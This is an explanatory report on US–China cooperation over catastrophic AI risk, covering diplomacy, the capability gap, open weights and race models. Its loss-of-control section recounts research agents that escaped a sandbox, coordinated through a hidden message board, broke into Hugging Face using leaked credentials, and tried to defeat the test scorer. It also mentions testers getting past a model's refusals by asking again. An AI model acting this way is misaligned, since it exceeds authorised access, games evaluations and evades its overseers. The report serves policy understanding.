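# US–China cooperation on catastrophic AI risk, and the place of other states

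## What risks and what kinds of cooperation are in question?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today these models write software, answer expert questions in science and increasingly work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little human supervision. American and Chinese companies build almost all of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty scientists created by the UN General Assembly, found that the United States holds 75% of the computing power ("compute") in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China holds 15%, and all other countries together hold 10%.

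The two governments treat AI as a contest that each fears losing, but they share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or worse. Such a catastrophe could come from misuse, loss of control, or a war or accident caused by military AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council in September 2026 that no single country can contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His list of risks included concentration of power instead of military AI.

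### Misuse

In a case of misuse, a person or group sets out to do large-scale harm and an AI system supplies the skill they lack. Biological weapons cause the most worry. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. The tests did not establish that the models would help, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues think it is hard to judge how far practical obstacles still hold people back.

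The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same tools, and nobody yet knows which side gains more.

An epidemic that starts in one country can spread to others within days, and an attacker in one country can shut down a hospital network in another. The means of attack can also cross borders, because some companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company cannot recall such a model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards. Strict rules in one country therefore only partly protect its people if a developer elsewhere releases a similarly capable open-weight model.

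### Loss of control and the break-in at Hugging Face

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not authorise and cannot stop. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require a system that can get round its overseers and keep going, tends to use that ability against their wishes, and has enough access to do damage. In February 2026, using evidence up to December 2025, they judged that systems lacked the ability because agents failed on long tasks and lost track of what they were doing. By July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was warning that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions. It also warned that cases of disobedience were accumulating, and a large one occurred that month.

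OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a known vulnerability and must retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model OpenAI had tried, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some tasks had no solution.

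The agents stuck on these tasks could all fetch software from a shared internal store, and one began leaving messages there for others in the names of folders. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Those counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and one from the research group Redwood Research.

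Roughly 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. A flaw in the software store let agents reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had run their own code on 41 of the "workers" behind Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

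No human told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Some noted that it lay outside their task and carried on; one log entry says "This is arguably unauthorized" and, a few words later, "Yet goal solution." Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their reasoning logs show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to a search for ready-made answers. OpenAI's version of the test never included the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

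OpenAI's staff had warnings. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an earlier version of the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on the 19th, connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th and disclosed its own role on the 21st.

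OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot". It was not a full loss of control, since the company could shut the agents down once it checked on them, and OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have caught the behaviour. But the incident weakens the February judgement on one point, because agents that might each have lost track of a large project alone kept such projects going for days by handing work to one another.

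METR's findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked from data the company supplied, and had AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, read much of some 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that no important redaction went unexplained. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident.

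Both companies are American, but the method did not depend on where the victim's servers were. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

### War or accident through military AI

Military AI could lead to catastrophe even if no terrorist uses it and no system escapes its operators. Armed forces can use AI to sift intelligence, suggest targets, guide weapons and defend networks. A false reading by one of these systems, or an action that no commander ordered, could start or widen a war, and their speed leaves people less time to catch the mistake. The harm crosses a border almost by definition, because a foreign government has to decide what the action meant.

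In the Hugging Face affair, four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had struck a Chinese power grid during a naval stand-off, officials in Beijing would have spent those days guessing whether Washington had ordered the attack, and officials in Washington could not have told them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, told VOA that word of any incident touching nuclear command-and-control should reach both countries' leaders quickly. Concern about this route rests more on such reasoning than on recorded events.

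### A ladder of cooperation

Governments could respond to these dangers together in ways that differ greatly in cost. One can arrange them as a ladder of five rungs.

| Rung | What it could consist of | What a government reveals | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Regular meetings on AI risk | Which dangers worry it | Very little |
| Notifying | Alerts to the other side after a serious incident | That something failed, and often how | The option of silence |
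| Shared tests and standards | Common methods for measuring what a model can do and how safe it is | Its methods, perhaps its results | The freedom to set its own pass mark |
| Mutual limits | A ban on one use, or duties that begin at an agreed level of ability | Enough for the other side to check compliance | A use or a capability it might want |
| Joint institutions | A standing body that tests, inspects or settles disputes | Continuing access to people, records or sites | Part of the final say |

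The order is rough. A ban on something neither side wants to do may cost less than a frank exchange of test results.

Talks can be track 1, between governments, or track 2, between scientists or former officials who have no authority to commit a government. In September 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported the launch of a track 1 dialogue, the SI Dialogue on AI risks and benefits. Because track 2 participants cannot commit anyone, they can raise ideas that a serving diplomat could not raise without seeming to make an offer, and they can keep talking when official relations are bad. But a track 2 agreement binds no one until a government takes it up. The UN panel combines features of both tracks. The General Assembly created it, but its members, who include two Chinese and two American scientists, serve in a personal capacity.

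Notification would take more than a hotline. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job. Triolo thinks the likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in might not have counted even if it had crossed a border. Diplomats class notification as a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build.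 But an alert also shows a rival what a country's AI systems can do and where the safeguards failed. Governments can also pass on only what their companies have noticed, and OpenAI did not notice the July incident until the 19th.

Cooperation on tests and standards would have little to build on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that jurisdictions lack comparable evaluation standards and that companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Two governments could share a testing method and keep the results private, but for some dangers the method is sensitive too. For example, a good test of whether a model can help build a pathogen has to specify which steps are hard. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested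 and may behave differently. No agreement would remove this technical problem, so passing a common standard might prove less than both sides would like.

Mutual limits need verification, which means each party can check that the other is keeping its word. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council systems for verifying commitments and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would limit how AI is used. A limit on capability, such as a promise not to train systems past a certain level, would require each government to give up an advantage it is spending heavily to obtain, and to let its rival look closely enough to be sure it was complying.

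Official American aims are mostly on the lower rungs of cooperation. Before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed four aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: to prevent misunderstandings, to share good practice in testing advanced models, to keep human judgement in control, and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Keeping human judgement in control could be a mutual limit if someone were able to check it, but is otherwise only a declaration. In Shenzhen, President Trump told leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. That objection would apply to a joint institution with any power over American companies.

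### Two countries, or more?

Any of the five rungs could include two governments or twenty. The states that press hardest for a place are the middle powers, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, which have real influence in world affairs but less than the United States or China. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* offers one working definition, countries with some means to influence world events, whether through size, wealth, technology, diplomacy or arms, and estimates that perhaps ten or fifteen members of the G20 fit it easily. Other countries are harder to classify. Some people in India and Brazil aspire to great-power status, Russia already regards itself as a superpower despite its weak economy and dependence on China, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have ambitions well beyond their size.

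AI makes the boundary harder to draw, because the usual measures of a country's weight, such as population and GDP, do not match what it could contribute to these talks. The Netherlands and Taiwan are small, but the Dutch firm ASML and Taiwan's TSMC each dominate a step in making the advanced chips that AI developers everywhere depend on. Some larger economies have much less to offer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judges that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. A list of participants based on population or GDP would differ a good deal from one based on chips, laboratories or skilled testers, and each country has a reason to prefer the measure that would include it.

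The first question is whether the United States and China can cooperate to prevent an AI catastrophe while they compete over the same technology. The second is whether, if they can, other states should be included. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone could think a bilateral deal quite possible but object that it would give Australians, for example, no say over AI agents that break into Australian systems. It is also possible to want every affected state in the talks while doubting that Washington and Beijing would say anything useful there.

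## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In 2024 their presidents also agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements is a treaty, and no signed document on AI is publicly known. The record consists of each government's own summaries and of remarks to reporters. The most striking claim of 2026 has only one source, an American official.

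The table gives each result in order, with its place on the ladder of cooperation.

| Date | Result | Who has stated it | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A day of AI talks in Geneva | Both governments | Talking |
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | A mutual limit in form, with no means of checking it |
| May 2026 | A promise of new AI talks | China's foreign ministry; the US Treasury secretary in an interview | Talking |
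| 20 September 2026 | AI talks alongside trade talks in New York | Both governments | Talking |
| 23–25 September 2026 | The SI Dialogue | Both governments, under different names | Talking |
| 23–25 September 2026 | The incident channel | Both governments | Notifying, once it works |
| 19 November 2026 | Support for "minimal" safeguards | Trump, to reporters | Talking |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | The US Treasury secretary in an interview | A mutual limit in form, with no text and no means of checking it |

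### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks resulted from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in California in November 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said the officials had exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks.

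Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary contained the same point, so this is still the best-documented commitment the two countries have made about military AI.

The commitment is also narrow. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the systems that would warn a president of an attack or software that might recommend a response. The two leaders set up no way to check compliance. They also gave up little by making the promise, because neither government had announced any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

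Biden left office two months later, and the Geneva talks did not resume under Donald Trump. Preparations for new talks became public in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would be the first official AI dialogue under Trump.

### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, presented the visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. It also recorded that the two presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have repeated at each later meeting.

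Beijing confirmed the plan for AI talks on 19 May. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed that their governments would begin a dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages much of the relationship with China, told CNBC that month that he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the guardrails and then spread them to the rest of the world, whereas Guo had not suggested that either government would supply the rules.

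Specialists disagreed about how much the promise was worth. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and credited the summit with moving AI into a more practical framework. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, collected expert views in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* and introduced them by referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. For two months there was little evidence to settle the question. On 24 July, asked about the planned talks, another foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said only that China was ready to work with the United States to carry out the presidents' consensus on AI, according to a Chinese financial news report, 财联社's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

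The talks finally took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in Washington. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is mostly about trade and has one sentence on AI. Four days after the talks, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so "first" can only mean the first in a new series.

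Bessent disclosed the only concrete proposal known from that day, a US suggestion that each country notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. The Chinese side seems to have regarded the session as a first step. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short and that the two countries would discuss specific issues in November.

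The governments tied AI to the trade negotiations by assigning it to Bessent and He. Foreign-policy and security officials had led the talks in Geneva. The new arrangement gives AI a place on a busy calendar of meetings and puts it before people with direct access to both presidents. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

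### The Washington summit

Trump played down the subject on the main day of Xi's visit. On the morning of 24 September he posted that "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI, would be a big topic of discussion. He added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position. Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development under human control. Roytburg saw this as an early sign that Trump's public posture did not fully match his government's private diplomacy.

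The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and Beijing gave its own version the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Stan and Berkowitz, 2026) reports the American wording. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, gives the Chinese wording. 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reports a foreign ministry spokesperson's answer on 26 September, which gives China's position on the name.

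| Point | American version | Chinese version, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US Artificial Intelligence Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
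| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China takes the American position seriously and respects the American wording |

The two versions match closely apart from the name. Both governments promised to exchange views, which doesn't commit either to change what it does. They also promised a channel, without defining what counts as an incident. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what kind of notification each side would give.

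The White House claimed more about the name than Beijing confirmed. Respecting another government's wording does not require adopting it, and China kept using its ordinary word for artificial intelligence. In the Chinese account of the November summit, Xi still spoke of AI. Trump has not kept to the new term either. He told Fox News that month, "We're leading in AI by a lot."

The dispute over the word "superintelligence" matters because the word also appears in the description of the incident channel. AI researchers normally use it for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, and no one claimed that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in fit that description. On a strict reading, such a break-in would not be an "SI incident". The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so American officials are unlikely to read it so strictly. An agreed definition of an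 incident would settle whether such break-ins count.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue on superintelligence but that the dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. That limit allows bilateral talks and an alert channel.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This work is separate from the AI talks, but it would matter if an AI system caused an accident between the two armed forces. A working group met in Washington for the first time on 2 and 3 November, according to a Pentagon statement reported in UA.News' *美国和中国同意发展危机沟通机制*. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

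Earlier military hotlines give some reason for caution, because one side may cut off contact during a dispute, when the two countries most need it. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but UA.News reports that it has been little used since.

### What Bessent promised for November

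On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group that promotes contact between the two countries. His speech shows how far work had got on the four aims already described. As quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the dialogue had begun but only expected an exchange on testing, and the channel was still being built.

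An exchange on testing would take the two countries to the third rung, shared tests and standards, for the first time. A Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 had similar ideas and listed three subjects for November. The first was a common way to classify and grade AI risks, so that both governments would mean the same thing by "major risk" and "serious loss of control". Shared testing needs such a scale, since a test result means little until both sides agree on how bad it is. The second subject was rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and what happens if a government fails to report. The third was placing AI in a wider framework in which more countries could be heard. But the American speech and the Chinese commentary only state intentions, and no agreement on testing or grading has followed.

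Bessent told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. It was their third meeting that year, and it came three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, quoted Xinhua's account, in which Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had said much the same about human control in Washington two months earlier. The Chinese side announced no new AI measure, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal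 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted that the Chinese summary left out the dispute over chips.

Trump went further than he had in September, telling reporters that he and Xi thought it positive to have safety measures, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what minimal measures would mean, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. After meeting Trump and Xi together that day, Russian President Vladimir Putin spoke of a general agreement to watch for security threats from AI. Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Back at the White House on 20 November, he spoke of "joint guardrails", Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* for The Epoch Times.

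In eight weeks, Trump moved from leaving AI where it was to promising joint guardrails. The change need not contradict his speech in Shenzhen against "globalist regulation", because he could accept safeguards agreed with Xi alone while rejecting rules written by many countries. But he has not named any guardrails. His promise mainly helps American officials who want to negotiate them, because they can now point to his support.

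### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the boldest claim about Shenzhen the day after the meeting, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he ranked this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

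Bessent described the agreement in two ways that differ in scope. His first phrase, "any military decisions", would cover a drone choosing a target or a defence system firing at an incoming missile. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would cover the start of a campaign but could leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines once it was under way. "Involved" is also vague, because it would include a commander who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds with no time to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

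China has not publicly confirmed the claim. Xi's appeal for AI to remain under human control is compatible with it, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more information but had received no answer by the time it published. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

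Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he travelled with Trump to Asia and is the lead official on relations with China. But an understanding known only from one side's account offers weak protection, because Beijing could later give a different version without breaking any published promise. The Lima statement covers far less ground, but a Chinese official who denied it would have to contradict his own government's summary.

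The United States could show through its own practice what the understanding means, but so far it has not. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the US military as Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Such a command could require strict human approval or very little. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI. Frudd reported in November that neither had passed.

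### Has the Dialogue met, and does the channel work?

There is no public confirmation that the SI Dialogue held its promised November session. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese newspaper's website, both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were discussing the agenda and participants, online and in person, as part of their trade consultations. That report is the only source for the date. On 24 November, Caixin still described the session as due that month. Neither government has published an account of the session, which may have taken place quietly or been postponed. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen does not replace a meeting of technical staff.

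The channel, too, is so far only a promise. In September the White House said that the two countries had agreed on one, but in November Bessent was still speaking of setting it up. After Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported more cautiously that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a mechanism for notifying each other, and that its scope and operation remained unclear. Neither government has announced that the channel is open, named the offices at each end or reported an alert.

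The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expects Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time that year. No AI agreement has been announced for it. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so any result there is more likely to come from the two presidents' meeting than from the full group. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents stepping into every one. For AI, that would mean officials who keep meeting between summits and a hotline that officials answer.

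## Why might managing the risk require China?

The case for bringing China into the management of AI risk is a short argument:

1. A catastrophe that began in either country would reach both.
2. China's AI is close enough to the frontier to cause one.
3. If one country holds back alone, the other does the dangerous work instead.
4. Adequate control therefore needs both.

An American who thinks the Chinese government is hostile could accept every step of this argument, and so could a Chinese official who thinks the US government is hostile, because no step depends on goodwill.

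### Would a catastrophe spread?

The case for involving China starts from the claim that harm from AI can cross borders. That claim holds for epidemics, escaped AI systems and military accidents, but is much weaker for smaller harms, since most AI accidents would mainly hurt the country where they happened. The argument therefore supports cooperation on the worst dangers, but gives Washington little reason to negotiate with Beijing over problems such as faulty hiring software.

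American companies run the most capable AI systems, so a catastrophe involving such systems would be more likely to start in the United States than in China, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. China therefore has at least as much reason to want a say over American laboratories as the United States has to want one over China's.

### How close is China to the frontier?

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by asking how long ago the best American model scored what the best Chinese model scores today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The average covers only the period before any Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so it leaves out the strongest Chinese models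 of 2026.

A second measure compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. This is a rough stand-in for the gap between China and the US, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the closed one was not significantly better. When the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months.

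Those figures cover general ability. For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

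AISI warns against reading too much into these results, because the simulated networks had no one defending them and the testers made no special effort to draw out the Chinese models' full ability. The results also don't measure skills outside cyber or show that open models will repeat the large jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker on cyber tasks than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber.

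Other evidence suggests that all these numbers are too small. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* estimates from private tests that the gap is almost twice as large as public ones show. (Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.) American laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased for months, so comparisons of released models leave those out.

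Press reports give very different impressions. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap that small is compatible with a lag of months. The 8 points between open and closed models on Epoch's index in early 2026 were only about 5% of the leading score, but they represented four months of progress. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model for a fraction of the price. Its evidence includes a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven models built an online coffee shop. Most produced a site that worked perfectly, including Kimi K3 for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. Since most models completed the task, the test is useful for comparing their prices but not for showing which of them is most capable.

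The gap may now be widening. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported an estimate that the gap was up to nine months because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American laboratories had made their models harder to copy.

China might still be able to cause a catastrophe even though its models lag American ones by four to nine months. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, Chinese models would reach that level some months after American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* offers the rule of thumb that people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI today to come from China about six months later. This is still a forecast, because no test has shown that any model, Chinese or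 American, can cause harm on that scale. But models already have some of the skills involved. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What open weights change

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI's testers rarely needed to remove DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards, because it refused tasks only occasionally and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

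An American company can limit its most dangerous model to chosen customers, but this protects the public only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. AISI describes the interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. Shortening it from ten months to four leaves defenders less than half as long. American companies also publish open-weight models, but the leading ones are Chinese. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. So the first open-weight model to match a restricted American one will most likely come from a Chinese company, over which American regulators have no authority.

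Any restriction would also reduce the benefits of open weights. Users can run the models privately and cheaply, and safety researchers can study them from the inside. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash already run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero. A narrower rule could preserve most of these benefits by imposing extra duties only above a defined level of ability, called a capability threshold. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the gap would matter less for misuse, but an agent in a Chinese data centre could still escape its operators' control.

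### If one country holds back alone

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with this claim. If Amodei is right, a long American pause would move the dangerous work to China without preventing it.

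The claim assumes that China would keep developing AI at the same pace if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, arguing that Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by following American ones. They train models on the outputs of stronger American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American laboratories have already proven at their own expense. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

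The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the institute estimates that distillation cuts it by six and a half months. If American laboratories held each new model for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese laboratories would also have to wait six months longer to distill it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the American lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it.

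The evidence on distillation is scarce, as ChinaTalk admits. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. The better those defences work, the less Chinese progress depends on American progress, and the less an American slowdown would hold China back. A laboratory that has caught up also has nobody left to copy, and would continue, perhaps slowly, with its own compute.

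Other Chinese strengths probably would not make up the difference quickly. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that power is of little use without advanced chips, which China lacks. Chinese-origin AI researchers are also not leaving American institutions in large numbers. Of 100 who worked at these institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

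So if only one country restrains its developers, only part of the work moves elsewhere, and it moves slowly. The United States could probably take extra months for safety without China doing the same, but it could not take years unless it also had some way to hold China back. How much time the safety work needs is unknown, and this is the weakest point in the argument that both countries must act because either could cause a catastrophe. Even if both must act, they would not necessarily have to sign an agreement. China might restrain its developers for its own reasons, or the United States might try to keep China from acquiring dangerous capabilities by restricting exports of advanced chips and related technology.

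### What race models add

Whether either country would choose restraint depends on what it expects the other to do. Simple mathematical models can show how those expectations interact. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains an early one.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards other teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

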